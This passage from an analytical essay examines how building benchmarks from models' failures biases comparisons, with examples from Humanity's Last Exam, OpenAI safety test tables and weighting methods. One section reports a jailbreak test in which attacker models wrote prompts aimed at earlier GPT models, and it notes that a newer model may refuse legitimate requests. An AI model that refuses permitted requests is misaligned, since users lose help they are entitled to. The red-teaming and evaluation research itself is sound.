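Builders can reduce the effect by running the model several times and keeping only the items it fails every time. With four runs, about 19 of the 300 uncertain items stay in the test along with the 200 impossible ones, and the model's expected score on a fifth run is about 4 percent.

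For a successor, let q be the new model's chance of answering an item correctly. Its expected score is:

E[q(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

If the new model is as likely as the old one to answer each item correctly, it also scores 21 percent. If the two models' chances are unrelated, the new model scores 65 percent, its ordinary accuracy. Running the old model again therefore shows how much of a rise is luck, but not how much comes from the two models having different weaknesses.

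The blogger shash42 notes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that real models' errors are related, since many of the removed items may simply have been easier. But even a small random element can make benchmark scores grow faster than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

### The first scores on Humanity's Last Exam

Model scores on *Humanity's Last Exam* started near the bottom of the scale. The models that screened its questions included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question that required a written answer advanced to human reviewers only if the models could not solve it. A multiple-choice question advanced if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

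On the finished exam, Phan and colleagues report 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 4.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 4.6 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8.0 for o1. Grok 2 scored 3.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 6.6. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which cannot read images, scored 8.5 and 13.4 percent on the text-only questions.

The organisers attribute the scores above zero to noise, since a model can guess the right answer on one run and miss it on another. They left such questions in rather than filter more strictly. They warn that small changes near zero "are not strongly indicative of progress".

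A rough calculation supports the warning. About 24 percent of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. Someone who guessed on those and left the rest blank would score up to 4.8 percent on average, which is higher than the scores of four of the eight models. With 2,500 questions, the difference between 2.7 and 4.6 percent is too large to be explained by which questions happened to be in the exam. But it could still come from differences in how the two models guess rather than in their knowledge.

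The first scores also indicate that the successor effect on this exam was probably a few points at most. The filter stopped most of the attempts, so at least one model usually answered correctly. If the remaining questions had been hard only for the models in the filter, comparable models outside it would have answered a large share of them. But two outside models, Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1, did only about as well as GPT-4o and o1, respectively, so most of the remaining questions were evidently hard for every model of that generation. An effect of a few points would still matter for a comparison such as o3-mini's 5.4-point lead over its predecessor, o1.

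Later gains are much larger than that. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would exceed 50 percent by the end of 2025. In the 2026 physics audit described earlier, GPT-5.6-Sol solved about half of the exam's physics questions in at least one attempt, even under the original answer keys. Counting a success in any of several attempts gives a higher score than a single run, but neither lucky reruns nor differences in the models' weaknesses can plausibly explain a rise this large from below 10 percent.

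The exam still can't show whether a new model has lost abilities that earlier models had, because the filter removed the questions those models could answer. The organisers say high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions with checkable answers. To support that claim fully, someone would also have to test the model on the questions rejected as too easy. Older exams such as MMLU provide part of that test.

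### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

Chatbot developers have used the same approach to test safety. When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card describing the model's safety tests. These include the Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations based on real use of its products. An automatic grader checks the model's replies against OpenAI's content policies, and the score is the share of replies that comply.

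OpenAI introduced the benchmarks because models were doing so well on its older tests that the scores no longer showed much. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said that it meant the new set to be harder and expected lower scores. In later cards, it added that it had built the tests around cases that its "existing models" did not yet handle well.

The table combines OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026). The scores for GPT-5.4 are the same in both.

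| Category | GPT-5.2 (March) | GPT-5.2 (April) | GPT-5.4 (both) | GPT-5.5 (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.9% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Harassment | 81.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% |
| Hate | 97.9% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 95.3% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
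| Violence | 90.9% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| Sexual content | 96.1% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 92.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 99.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 94.1% |

The scores don't always rise from one model to the next. GPT-5.5 scores below GPT-5.4 in six of the nine categories. OpenAI describes the two as on par, says most of the declines are not statistically significant, and attributes the low score for hate to translation requests that did not break its policies.

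There may still have been a successor effect. OpenAI does not say which models' failures it used. It was already using Production Benchmarks when it released GPT-5, so the original "existing models" were probably older than any model in the table. The largest jump would then have come between those models and the first one tested after them, and comparisons among the later models would be fairer. But OpenAI also says its datasets change over time. If it has since added failures by GPT-5.2, for example, the comparison between GPT-5.2 and its successors is also biased.

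Scores can change as much when an old model is retested as when a new model is released. In March, OpenAI reported a statistically significant improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 on nonviolent illicit behaviour, from 92.3 to 100 percent. By April, GPT-5.2's score had risen to 99.3 percent, leaving a difference of 0.7 points. On hate and on sexual content involving minors, GPT-5.2 was ahead of GPT-5.4 in March and behind it in April. OpenAI says that the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may vary slightly, but these changes between March and April are larger than most of the differences between models.

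OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) merges harassment with hate, yet its hate scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to those in the April card, which predates the merger. GPT-5.5's score rises from 86.8 to 100 percent. OpenAI appears to have carried over the older scores. If so, they can't be compared with the newer ones in the same row.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average use, so a reader should not conclude from GPT-5.4's 79 percent on harassment that a fifth of its replies are abusive. The warning does not address comparisons between models, though OpenAI says it includes earlier models' scores to "shed light on relative performance". Choosing cases because particular models failed them can distort those comparisons. OpenAI could make the caveat fuller by naming the models that supplied the failures and saying when it last added cases.

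### Hard cases and ordinary traffic

OpenAI has also estimated how its models behave in ordinary use. For the GPT-5.4 card, it took a broadly representative set of people's conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to find violations. The table compares the results with the March scores on the hard cases.

| Category | Hard cases passed, GPT-5.2 | Hard cases passed, GPT-5.4 | Violations per 100,000 ordinary replies, GPT-5.2 | Violations per 100,000 ordinary replies, GPT-5.4 |
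|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 81.0% | 79.0% | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Hate | 97.9% | 94.3% | 27.1 | 20.1 |
| Sexual content | 96.1% | 93.3% | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 99.1% | 96.6% | 7.2 | 5.0 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 92.3% | 100.0% | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| Self-harm | 95.3% | 98.7% | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.9% | 97.1% | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| Violence | 90.9% | 83.1% | 10.8 | 13.3 |

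In the first four categories, GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on the hard cases but better in ordinary traffic. In the other four, both tests rank the two models the same way. Many of the differences are small, and the card gives no margins of error for them. The ordinary-traffic figures for GPT-5.2 also come from its original replies, while those for GPT-5.4 come from the simulation. OpenAI later acknowledged that the simulation can give noticeably different rates even for the same model.

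The GPT-5.6 card has a fairer comparison, because OpenAI simulated both models. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that series, would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. One of the two statistically significant changes it predicted was a 40 percent increase in sexual content that broke the rules, from about 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. But on the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on sexual content, at 94.8 percent compared with 94.4 percent.

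So the hard cases showed no sign of the increase. The increase may not be real, since OpenAI tested many categories at a lenient threshold and did not correct for the number of tests. But if it is real, it is the kind of new failure that a test built on old failures can miss.

### Attacks written to beat earlier models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on the company's safety tests, including the Production Benchmarks. The successor effect is easier to see in the card's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it would normally refuse. OpenAI told other models to write prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. The table shows how often each model refused.

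| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

In a published caveat that covers this comparison, OpenAI says the earlier models' low refusal rates are expected because the prompts were designed to jailbreak them. Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in the GPT-6 series, also beats GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin. The gap could come from better training, prompts that no longer fit the new models, or both. OpenAI adds that Luna may refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

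Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which is a good check that the new models haven't just learned to recognise one attacker's style. It doesn't remove the successor effect, because OpenAI describes all the prompts as aimed at past models. A prompt that an attacker refined until it worked on GPT-5.6 Sol may fail on Astra because Astra has different weak points, and a prompt refined on Astra might succeed against it.

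OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is better suited to comparing models, because the attackers read each reply and adjust their next message, so they can look for the weaknesses of whichever model they face. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than the jump from 5.8 to 97.3 percent.

Tests that also include harmless requests show a smaller gain, and they show that the newer model answers fewer of those harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside group, sent both models biology requests, some of which it thought they should refuse. With OpenAI's safeguards in place, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent of those and Astra 82.9 percent. Sol answered 99 percent of the harmless requests and Astra 95.3 percent. The jailbreak test used different requests, so the two gains can't be compared directly. But the harmless requests reveal new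 failures that a collection of successful jailbreaks could not contain.

### What a set of old failures is good for

These tests are still worth building because serious failures are rare in ordinary use. If a model breaks a rule in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one violation on average. If a new model halves that rate, a developer would need about 240,000 replies from each model for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. By testing the new model on a few hundred known failures, the developer can find out with far fewer replies whether it still makes those mistakes.

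Software engineers similarly add a test when they fix a bug, so that they will notice if it comes back. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the new version has fewer bugs, but a failure is worth knowing about. A set of hard conversations can also reveal where a new model does worse than the old one. On gore, GPT-5.5 scored 80.0 percent, while the three GPT-5.6 models scored 70.8, 60.0 and 58.5 percent. OpenAI reported this as an exception to otherwise similar results.

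These sets give the best evidence about particular faults when the old model fails the same cases repeatedly. If it fails a case ten times out of ten and the new model passes ten times out of ten, the developer has very probably fixed that fault. A pass by the new model is weak evidence of a fix if the old model failed once and nobody tried again. Small sets add to the uncertainty. The published percentages for extremism would fit a set of 53 conversations, in which case GPT-5.5's drop from 100 to 92.5 percent would come from four replies.

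### What a claim of overall improvement needs

To claim that the new model is better overall, a developer also has to test it on cases the old model handled well. The change in the number of failures is new failures minus old failures fixed, and a test made of old failures measures only the fixes.

In the opening example, the company could draw a random 1,000 of the 9,900 conversations that the old model handled well and run the new model on them. If the new model fails on 60 of the 9,900, the sample should include about six of those failures. Each sampled conversation represents 9.9 in the whole group, so the company would estimate about 60 new failures, give or take 24. That equals the number of old failures the new model fixed, so the company would have no grounds for claiming an improvement. If the sample contained no failures, the whole group would probably contain no more than about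 30, and the new model would still have fewer failures overall than the old one.

This calculation treats each model's result on a conversation as fixed. When results vary from run to run, it is safer to draw a random sample of all conversations and run both models on it afresh. Otherwise, the old model's score still reflects the chance failures that put some conversations in the test and the chance successes that kept others out.

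The company could also reverse the test by collecting the new model's failures from the same 10,000 conversations and scoring the old model on them. The new model fails 40 of the original 100 and 60 others. The old model handled those 60 well, so each model scores 60 percent on the other's failures, and the two results together show a tie.

OpenAI's test of factual errors partly addresses this problem. It uses conversations in which people reported a mistake by an earlier model. For Astra, OpenAI measured how often the new model repeated the reported mistake and how often it made any mistake. The two rates can differ considerably, because a model can correct the reported mistake but make a new one in the same conversation.

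OpenAI found that, on conversations of this kind, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3 percent less often because it made more claims per reply. Neither figure covers conversations in which nobody reported a mistake by the earlier models, and a new model can also make new errors in those.

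## Can panels, outside selectors or weighting remove the bias?

A builder who needs a model to find hard questions can limit the bias by giving each model less influence, choosing the questions with models that won't be ranked, or recording each question's chance of entering the test and correcting for it afterwards. None of these methods fixes a wrong answer key. Fixing the key requires blinded annotators and a recheck of some undisputed items.

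### Larger and more varied panels

The own-vote penalty shrinks as a panel grows, but a larger panel means running more models on every candidate question. Hugging Face could use its whole leaderboard as a panel because it already had the results, but the builder of a new test has no existing results to use.

A larger panel doesn't reduce the loss that comes from a model's relatives, but spreading the seats across model lines helps, as Li found with panels of eight. On a panel of 16, Li could test only Qwen, the one line with enough models. Cutting Qwen from eight seats to one made a difference of 0.40 points, which could be chance. A very large panel is also hard to spread evenly, because the number of unrelated lines is limited. Li did not test whether a spread panel gives a better ranking.

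*Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses a panel of seven open models from seven developers to avoid bias towards any one model. The filter dropped a question as easy only if all seven answered it correctly with more than 80 percent confidence. Further steps removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven could answer from the options alone. Filtering removed 43 percent of MMLU and 69 percent of ARC, a set of school science questions, but hardly changed the ranking of 29 models on either. Panels of four to six of the same models removed slightly more questions.

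The published ARC scores still show an effect of panel membership. Yi-34B, which was on the panel, leads Llama 3 8B, which was not, by 1.9 points (about 67 correct answers) on the full set but by only 0.3 points (about 3 correct answers) on the filtered set. Mixtral-8x22B was also on the panel, and its lead over Yi shrank much less, from about 49 correct answers to 42.

The rule for easy questions explains most of this. A question counts as easy only if all seven panel members pass it, so removing easy questions never removes a member's failures but can remove an outside model's. For example, the lead of Gemma 2 27B, a panel member, over Phi-3.5-MoE, an outside model, fell from about 18 correct answers to 3. Strong outside models gain less because they rarely fail questions that every member passes.

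### Selecting with models outside the ranking

If the selecting model is not in the ranking, no ranked model is penalized for choosing items it fails. But the selection can still penalize some ranked models more than others, because their failures overlap more with the selecting model's. Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 items, as before, and an outside model C chooses the 200 items it fails. If A shares 100 of those failures and B shares 60, A scores 50 percent and B scores 70 percent, although both score 80 percent on the full set.

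The filtering experiment by Phang and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice, since the ranking depended on the filter even among models that did not share the filter's base model. On three of the four datasets, the weakest models scored slightly higher as the filter got stronger, even though scores generally fell. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models get some items right that stronger models get wrong, and a strong filter keeps these items while a weak one removes them.

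Builders also have to find a suitable outside model. The strongest models are usually the ones people most want to rank, so the outside model tends to be weaker. Questions that are too hard for it may be easy for the ranked models, as happened when Claude Haiku's filter left in clues that GPT-5.6 could use.

Builders who can't leave any model out of the ranking can have the models take turns. With two models, each is scored on the items that the other fails, as in the reversed chatbot test in the last section. Suppose only A fails x items, only B fails y, and both fail z. The scores are:

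A, on B's failures: y / (y + z)

B, on A's failures: x / (x + z)

As long as the models share some failures, the one with fewer total failures always scores higher. This works for two models, but ranking more than two requires grouping them, and models in different groups are then tested on different items.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) took archived answers to five benchmarks and split the models' owners (the companies or people who published them) into two halves. They chose items using the answers from one half's models, scored the other half's models on those items, and then swapped the halves. They compared each model only with others in its own half.

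They kept the half of the items on which five model lines differed least after allowing for ability, and checked how much this changed the ranking. They were not trying to make the benchmarks harder. The overall order stayed much the same, but many pairs of models from different lines that had been within one point of each other changed places. On four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of these pairs did so, compared with 11 to 25 percent for random sets of the same size and a similar mix of items. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the rate was no higher than for random sets. Taking away a model's own vote therefore doesn't settle which of two close models is better, because their order still depends on which items are in the test.

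Models in different halves can also be related. Zheng and Yang separately estimated how much each item favoured each line in each half. The two sets of estimates had a typical correlation of 0.31 to 0.59, depending on the benchmark, even though no owner was in both halves. Different owners often publish versions of the same base model, so one owner's version of Llama may help choose the items on which another owner's version is scored.

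Nobody has measured how many points models lose because of this, and Li describes it as an open question. Builders could keep each model line within one half, but then they couldn't directly compare a Llama model with a model in the other half.

### Giving every item a known chance

Builders can also let a model influence the choice of questions and correct the score afterwards. The correction requires knowing each question's inclusion probability, the chance that it is drawn into the test set.

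Suppose there are N candidate items. Let s be a model's score on an item (1 if it passes, 0 if it fails) and π the item's inclusion probability. The estimate of the model's accuracy on all N candidates is:

(1/N) × the sum of s/π over the sampled items

An item with a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts as ten items, itself and nine others that were not selected. If the sample were drawn many times, an item with score s and selection probability π would appear in a share π of the samples and add s/π each time, so it would add s on average. This holds for every candidate, so the estimate is unbiased. Survey statisticians have used this method since Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952.

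In the two-model example, the builder could test all 200 items that A failed and a random 80 of the 800 that A passed. The table shows the average result.

| Items | In the pool | Tested | Weight | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed | 200 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| A passed | 800 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 70 |

Without weights, A scores 80 out of 280, or 29 percent, and B scores 170 out of 280, or 61 percent. With weights, the estimates are:

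A: (0 × 1 + 80 × 10) / 1,000 = 80 percent

B: (100 × 1 + 70 × 10) / 1,000 = 80 percent

The weights depend only on how the builder drew the items, so they are the same for every model. They still work if researchers rerun A, change the prompt, or test A's relatives or successor. But the estimate applies only to the candidate pool, so if a model also wrote or retrieved the candidates, any bias from that step remains.

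Weighting makes the estimate less precise. B will pass more or fewer than 70 of the 80 items in some draws, and each item counts ten times, so B's estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points. A plain random sample of 280 items would have a standard error of 2.0 points. The test contains every item that A failed, but too few of the others to measure B's overall accuracy well.

The best split for measuring B's accuracy with 280 items is about 77 of A's failures and 203 of its passes, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. This is Neyman allocation, which takes more items from groups that are larger or have more varied results. Builders can't calculate this split exactly in advance because it depends on B's results.

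### Items that had no chance

Weighting can't help if the builder rejects every item that A passes. Those items have an inclusion probability of zero, so the test contains none of them to weight. Suppose A passes 800 of the 1,000 items in the pool, and B passes 100 of the 200 that A fails. The test doesn't show how B does on the other 800, so its accuracy on the full pool could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

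Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that when some items have no chance of selection, the estimate falls short by exactly what those items would have contributed. If the builder adds up B's correct answers, the estimate leaves out 700 of them, and B's accuracy appears to be 10 percent instead of 80. If the builder adds up errors instead, the estimate leaves out 100 errors, and B's accuracy appears to be 90 percent.

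The usual fix is to make some of the selections at random. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing uniformly from all the remaining items with a small probability and following the preferred selection rule the rest of the time, so that every item has some chance of selection. The SMART filter similarly kept a random tenth of the questions it had classed as easy and marked them for later analysis. Each of these could count as ten questions in a weighted score. The filter kept no such sample of the questions it removed as probable leaks from training data, so weighting can't correct for their removal.

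The chance of testing an item that A passed must not be too small, though. If the builder tests only 8 of the 800 items that A passed, each counts as 100, so one different answer from B moves B's estimated score by 10 points. The standard error rises to 9.3 points. The estimate is still unbiased, but an individual result is of little use.

### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name, which applies the same idea when an evaluator has many test items but labeling them all would be too expensive. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the evaluator gives those items a higher chance of selection. This resembles adversarial selection, except that the evaluator draws the items at random and records each item's probability of being selected.

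The evaluator chooses one item at a time, so the chances change after each draw. Let N be the number of items in the pool, M the number the evaluator will label, and q the chance of drawing the item chosen at step m. Kossen and colleagues use a weight that Farquhar and colleagues had derived:

weight = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1]

The estimated error is the average of the labelled items' errors, each multiplied by its weight. If every remaining item always has the same chance of selection, all the weights are 1. When the evaluator will label 100 of 1,000 items, the first item selected has a weight of 0.32 if its chance of selection was four times the average, and 3.7 if its chance was a quarter of the average.

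Choosing items the model is likely to get wrong reduces chance variation because these items contribute most to the total error. Without the weights, this choice overstates the error rate, as Kossen and colleagues confirmed. With the weights, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on simpler image tests and about half as many on a harder one.

They advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate, because it would make the same errors and so miss the model's confident mistakes. For one image classifier, using the classifier itself was less accurate than random sampling, while a simpler model of a different kind worked well as the surrogate.

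### Active testing on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation enough to use the method on language models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of repeatedly retraining it. In tests of Llama 2 versions on tasks such as classifying film reviews, the squared error of the estimates was typically 32 percent lower than with random sampling for the same number of labels. A surrogate a tenth of the size of the tested model was good enough, and Gemma 3 4B, from another developer, worked well as a surrogate for Llama models.

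The method failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose film reviews for a model of the same size. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to wrong labels. They found that 75 percent of the 45 reviews on which the tested model had the largest errors were mislabelled. A good surrogate predicts that the tested model will answer such items correctly, so it gives them a low chance of selection. If one is drawn anyway, the wrong label produces a large error, which a large weight then multiplies. The method worked again when the researchers removed the items with the largest errors. Wrong answer keys can therefore make a weighted estimate unstable as well as inaccurate.

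Those tasks had fixed labels, whereas most current models write out their answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted Berrada and colleagues' method to written answers, but it did no better than random sampling on any of four benchmarks. The surrogate sometimes gave a low chance of selection to an item on which the tested model was uncertain, and the resulting large weights dominated the estimate.

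Liu and colleagues therefore set the chances of selection by group. A small surrogate model answers each question ten times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers vary in meaning. The evaluator then uses an approximation of Neyman allocation to decide how many questions to label from each group, and draws them at random. Labelled questions in the same group all have the same weight, so no single question can have an extreme weight. The table shows how many labels each method needed for equally precise estimates.

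| Benchmark | Surrogate | Tested model | Labels, random sampling | Labels, grouped sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5 4B | Qwen 3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench | Qwen 3 VL 2B | Qwen 3 VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

The average saving is 22.9 percent. With 70 labels, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to 28 percent, which corresponds to a drop of up to about 15 percent in the typical error. The gain is modest but could matter when experts have to write or check each label. In every row, the surrogate and the tested model come from the same model line. That would cause bias under adversarial selection, but it doesn't here because the evaluator knows each item's inclusion probability.

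Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, reduce chance variation further with a second model that predicts the label of every item. The evaluator works out the error the tested model would have if each prediction were the true label. For every labelled item, the evaluator then makes this adjustment before applying the weights:

adjusted error = true error − λ × (predicted error − average predicted error)

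The term in brackets averages zero over the whole pool, so the adjustment adds no bias for any fixed value of λ. With the best λ, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the correction. If ρ is 0.8, the standard error falls by 40 percent. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested this on tabular and image data, so how much it would help with language models is unknown.

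All these methods choose items to measure one model well. The same weighted sample gives an unbiased estimate for any other model, but that estimate may be less precise, as it was for B. An evaluator who wants to rank several models has to choose a sample that measures all of them well.

### A random companion set

A simpler remedy is to publish a second, unfiltered set alongside the hard one. The builder draws it at random from all the candidate questions before any model has seen them, gives it the same expert review, and scores every model on both sets. The hard set shows what current models still get wrong, and the unfiltered set gives an unbiased comparison of the models on the whole pool of questions.

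Suppose the companion set is a random 200 of the 1,000 items in the example. A and B each pass about 160 of them, so they tie at around 80 percent. B's 50-point lead on A's failures therefore comes from the selection. The companion set is less useful for detecting small biases, because the difference between A and B has a standard error of 2.8 points. The builder would need around 4,000 items from a larger pool to measure that difference to within about 1.4 points.

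If B leads by 2 points on the companion set and 6 on the hard one, the larger lead could come from selection bias, but leads can also grow because a test is harder. A third model of similar strength that took no part in the selection can help distinguish between these explanations.

If the builder filters an existing benchmark, the original questions already have answer keys, so the only extra work in scoring the full set is running the models on it. Phang and colleagues and *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* both report scores on the full and filtered sets. If the questions are new, experts also have to check the answer keys of easy questions that would otherwise have been left out of the test.

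The companion set has to be a random sample. The unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA are not, because people wrote them after learning what the model tends to get wrong. The companion set can also become saturated, which is often why the builder wanted a hard set.

The builder can combine the two sets by weighting. In the example, A passed about 160 of the 200 companion items, so each of these can stand for five of the 800 items in the pool that A passed. Combining them with the 200 items that A failed gives an estimate of B's overall accuracy with a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the companion set alone.

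| Remedy | Main cost | Bias it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger panel | Running more models on every candidate | Each member's own-vote penalty | Losses from relatives on the panel |
| Panel spread across lines | Finding enough unrelated models | The extra loss of a line with many seats | Smaller losses for more lines |
| Outside selecting model | Leaving a suitable model out of the ranking | The own-vote penalty | An advantage for models that resemble it least |
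| Two halves that take turns | Two test sets, with no direct comparison between halves | The own-vote penalty | Effects of relatives in the other half |
| Weighting | Testing some items the selecting model passed | Selection bias in every model's overall score | More chance variation |
| Active testing | Running a surrogate on every candidate | The same as weighting, usually with fewer labels | Unstable estimates if the surrogate is badly wrong or keys are wrong |
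| Random companion set | Checking keys for easy items and running more tests | Selection bias in the comparison between models, on the companion set only | A biased score on the hard set |

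## What should a benchmark report disclose?

Builders who can't remove a selection bias can still tell readers about it. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) did this when it announced FrontierScience, a test of expert-level physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI had discarded some draft questions because its own internal models solved them, so it expected the test to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others".

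*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote short-answer questions for the Olympiad set. They had to change any draft question that an internal model answered correctly. Scientists wrote longer problems for the Research set, and discarded or substantially changed those on which a model scored highly. Experts then picked 100 of more than 500 Olympiad questions and 60 of more than 200 Research problems for the public sets. On the Olympiad questions, GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 76 percent, both averaged over 20 runs.

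The selection probably lowered the internal models' scores, because changing a question until a model fails it has much the same effect as keeping the questions it failed. But OpenAI doesn't name those models, or the ones it used for its Production Benchmarks, and it doesn't say how many drafts the internal models solved. It gives counts only for the later expert review, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much the scores fell.

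For GPT-5.2, even the direction of the bias is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't say how it relates to the internal models. If it was one of them or shares their weaknesses, its measured lead over Gemini, one question in 100, may be too small. If its weaknesses are different, the selection may have lowered its score no more than Gemini's.

A model that scores 77 percent is probably much stronger than models that failed the same questions, unless the selection was light or many of the failures were bad luck. GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting than the other models. With less reasoning it scored as low as 67.5 percent, a drop far larger than its lead.

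### What other builders disclose

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi et al., 2025) names its selecting models. The team made 23 reasoning tasks harder until Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash both scored below 70 percent on each. In one task, models had to work out whether a logical expression was true. Lengthening the expressions didn't make the task harder, because a selecting model solved them with a line of Python. The team then replaced some of the values with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python can't evaluate. They acknowledge that if the model hadn't used code, they might have stopped earlier, with a task too easy for models that use code.

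One benchmark paper warns that a fair comparison between the two models that helped select its questions and other models "may not be possible", and leaves those two out of its main results table. It expects newer versions of the models to fix this, but a new version can keep some of the old one's weaknesses. The main table already includes Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose reasoning version helped with the selection, and doesn't mark the connection.

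Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) give a fuller account in *APEX-Accounting*. Their benchmark has 160 accounting tasks, chosen from a pool of 599 and set in ten invented companies. They used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to find the 16 hardest tasks for each company, then kept the ten companies with the lowest average scores on those tasks. They warn that this may have lowered the scores of these three models and related models.

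Benchek and colleagues don't believe that the filter determined the ranking, partly because Claude Fable 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, came first and GPT-5.6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.5, came third. But Claude Fable 5 could have lost points to the filter and still come first. Second place is more doubtful. Muse Spark 1.1, from Meta, which had no model in the filter, scored 52.6 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.5 percent. That gap could be due to chance or to a two-point penalty for GPT-5.6 Sol.

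Scores on the whole pool would help show whether the selection penalized the selecting models' families, but Benchek and colleagues don't publish them. The closest substitute is a set of ten public tasks from an imaginary law firm, the company that ranked eleventh in difficulty. The four ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google score an average of 10.2 points higher on these tasks than on the main benchmark, while the other five score 3.1 points higher. Such a penalty could produce this pattern, but ten tasks from one company are too few to establish it, and the same filter also chose that company.

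Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) do publish scores from before and after filtering in *Iris Content Guard*, where filtering could bias scores upward. They tested models that flag harmful conversations on ten public test sets built around different safety policies. To fit the sets to their own policy, they removed the items whose labels both DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash disputed, about 16 percent of the total. Both models are also in the comparison, and removing items that both get wrong raises their scores. The table shows average F1 scores on users' requests.

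| Model | All requests | After filtering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.819 | 0.874 | +0.055 |
| Iris Content Guard | 0.816 | 0.941 | +0.125 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (selecting model) | 0.779 | 0.942 | +0.163 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (selecting model) | 0.770 | 0.940 | +0.170 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.767 | 0.935 | +0.168 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 0.722 | 0.886 | +0.164 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 0.690 | 0.862 | +0.172 |

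The selecting models gained no more than Qwen and the two GPT-OSS models, so there is no sign that voting gave them a special advantage. But the ranking changed considerably, with Shieldstral falling from first to sixth and GLM rising from third to first. Some of this change may be legitimate, since the aim was to remove labels that conflicted with the policy, but readers could not have seen it from the filtered scores alone.

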